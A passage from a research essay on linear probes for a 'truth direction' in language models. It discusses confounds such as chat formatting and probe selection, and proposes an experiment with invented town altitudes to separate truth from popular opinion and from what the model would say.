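The evidence on uniformity is mixed. Marks and Tegmark found that the truth direction for affirmative statements about cities differed from the one for their negations, which Herrmann and Levinstein see as weak evidence against uniformity. *Inference-Time Intervention* (2023) trained a second probe at right angles to the first and still beat chance, so a single direction doesn't hold all the relevant information. *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* (2024) warns that probes trained on one or a few datasets may fit accidental features of those datasets, and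 looks for a probe that works across many.

A small subspace could still satisfy the uniformity condition. Herrmann and Levinstein define uniformity relative to the available methods, and one fixed rule that reads both t_G and t_P would be uniform. The harder problem is that a direction can be uniform without representing truth. People have opinions about cities, animals and chemistry, so a direction that represents common opinion can work across all three. It would also work on topics where nobody has labels, and researchers would then mistake common opinion for knowledge.

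Schouten and colleagues add to the steering evidence on whether a model uses the direction a probe finds. They moved the representation of a first sentence along that direction and measured where the next sentence then fell along it. They conclude that the direction is one of the causes of the model's later judgement. Sturgeon and colleagues found a modest link between probe scores and behaviour. Their fine-tuned characters defended about 7% of the statements whose probe score was one standard deviation below average, and 27% of those one standard deviation above.

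Herrmann and Levinstein propose testing use through practical choices. If someone shifts the model's internal representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood, the model should stop recommending an umbrella for a walk in the rain. But this test would not separate truth from assertability either, because a recommendation is also something the model says. The two differ when the model must act correctly while talking to someone who is wrong. If a customer insists on a part that doesn't fit, a truth feature should govern which part the model orders, while an assertability feature should govern what it tells the customer.

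### Confounds in public checkpoints

Released models usually differ in data, training objective, prompt format and how far their activations moved, all at once. The chat format alone can break a probe. Sturgeon and colleagues trained their main probe on plain text and applied it to statements inside a chat template. In Llama 3.3 70B, it still ranked true statements above false ones at layer 56, with an AUROC of 0.92. It fell to chance at layers 24 to 30, even though the study reports some of its results from layer 30. Adding unrelated encyclopedia facts to the prompt also shifted scores. In Qwen3 8B, one set of these facts changed the gap between the two kinds of historical falsehood by more than the character's own biography did, and in the opposite direction.

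In *Believe It or Not* (2025), a study of false facts that researchers implant in models, probes gave high scores to false claims in multiple-choice and chat formats, even in the base model, where no false facts had been implanted. The paper suggests that the probes may generalise poorly to those formats.

Choosing the probe creates a subtler bias. In the study of role-play, a truth probe's average AUROC on statement sets it was not trained on was 0.80 at layer 28 of Llama, 0.85 at layer 30 and 0.70 at layer 32. *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) found that accuracy peaks in the middle layers and that linear classifiers beat a small neural network. Picking the best layer and type of probe separately for each checkpoint can hide a real change between checkpoints. Choosing the best of several probes also tends to overstate its accuracy, because the winner is partly lucky. If ten probes all have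 a true accuracy of 0.70, measured with a standard error of 0.02, the best of them will score about 0.73 on average. Choosing by accuracy on uncontroversial statements favours the opinion direction in the opening example, which scores 100% on them.

### An experiment that would separate the hypotheses

A decisive test needs many statements that are true and unpopular, or false and popular, and a source of truth that doesn't depend on opinion. Invented facts could provide both. Suppose a program generates 1,000 pairs of imaginary towns and assigns each town an altitude. Survey records list the altitudes correctly. Popular articles state which town in each pair is higher, and for 200 of the pairs, most of the articles are wrong. Researchers then continue pretraining one base model on all of these texts. They must check that the model can work out the correct answers for those 200 pairs when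 a prompt refers to the survey, because otherwise a failed probe would only show that the model doesn't know the answers.

From this starting checkpoint, they train several copies with the same prompts and number of steps. One copy learns from the preferences of raters who have seen only the articles. Another gets a reward when its answer matches the program, and a third when its answer matches a key compiled from the articles. A fourth gets random rewards, with training strong enough to move its activations about as far as the others'. This copy shows how well a probe still works after changes unrelated to truth or opinion.

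The truth probe is trained only on the 800 undisputed pairs, which contain equal numbers of affirmative and negated sentences. Researchers choose its layer in advance and apply the probe, without retraining it, to the disputed pairs in every copy. The table shows roughly what share of the disputed pairs the probe should label correctly under each hypothesis, if that hypothesis were exactly right and training had its intended effect.

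| What the direction represents | Starting checkpoint | Raters who read the articles | Correct key | Key from the articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Popular opinion | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| What the model would answer | Near 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

Real results would fall in between. With 200 disputed pairs, the margin of error is about seven points, so anything from 43% to 57% would be hard to distinguish from chance. A second probe, trained on disputed pairs with the program's labels, would show whether the truth could be read along another direction, as it could in the experiments with Alice.

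Some controls already exist. A classifier that sees only the wording would show how much the wording alone reveals about the label. A probe trained to distinguish likely from unlikely text would test for plausibility, and *The Linear Centroids Hypothesis* (2026) describes a suitable dataset that contains no factual statements. The fine-tuned models in *Social Priors* allow another check, because each treats one invented world as true and three as false. Negation should lower the scores of claims about a model's own world and raise the scores of claims about the other three. The frozen direction kept an AUROC of 0.94 to 1.00 on ordinary true and false statements in all 15 of these models, but at a 1% false-positive rate its median true-positive rate was only 50%.

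Researchers could test whether the model uses the feature by having it plan a water channel that must run downhill between two towns, while the user repeats the common mistake about which town is higher. They would then shift the activations along the feature's direction and check whether this changes the route, the reply to the user, or both.

This design would still leave room for doubt. The model would have learned the invented facts late and from few texts, and it may not store them the way it stores the location of Paris. The survey records are also only reliable text, so a direction that tracked what survey records imply would produce the same numbers in the first row of the table as a direction that tracked truth. Making a random part of the records wrong would not help, because the model could not then learn the truth about those towns.
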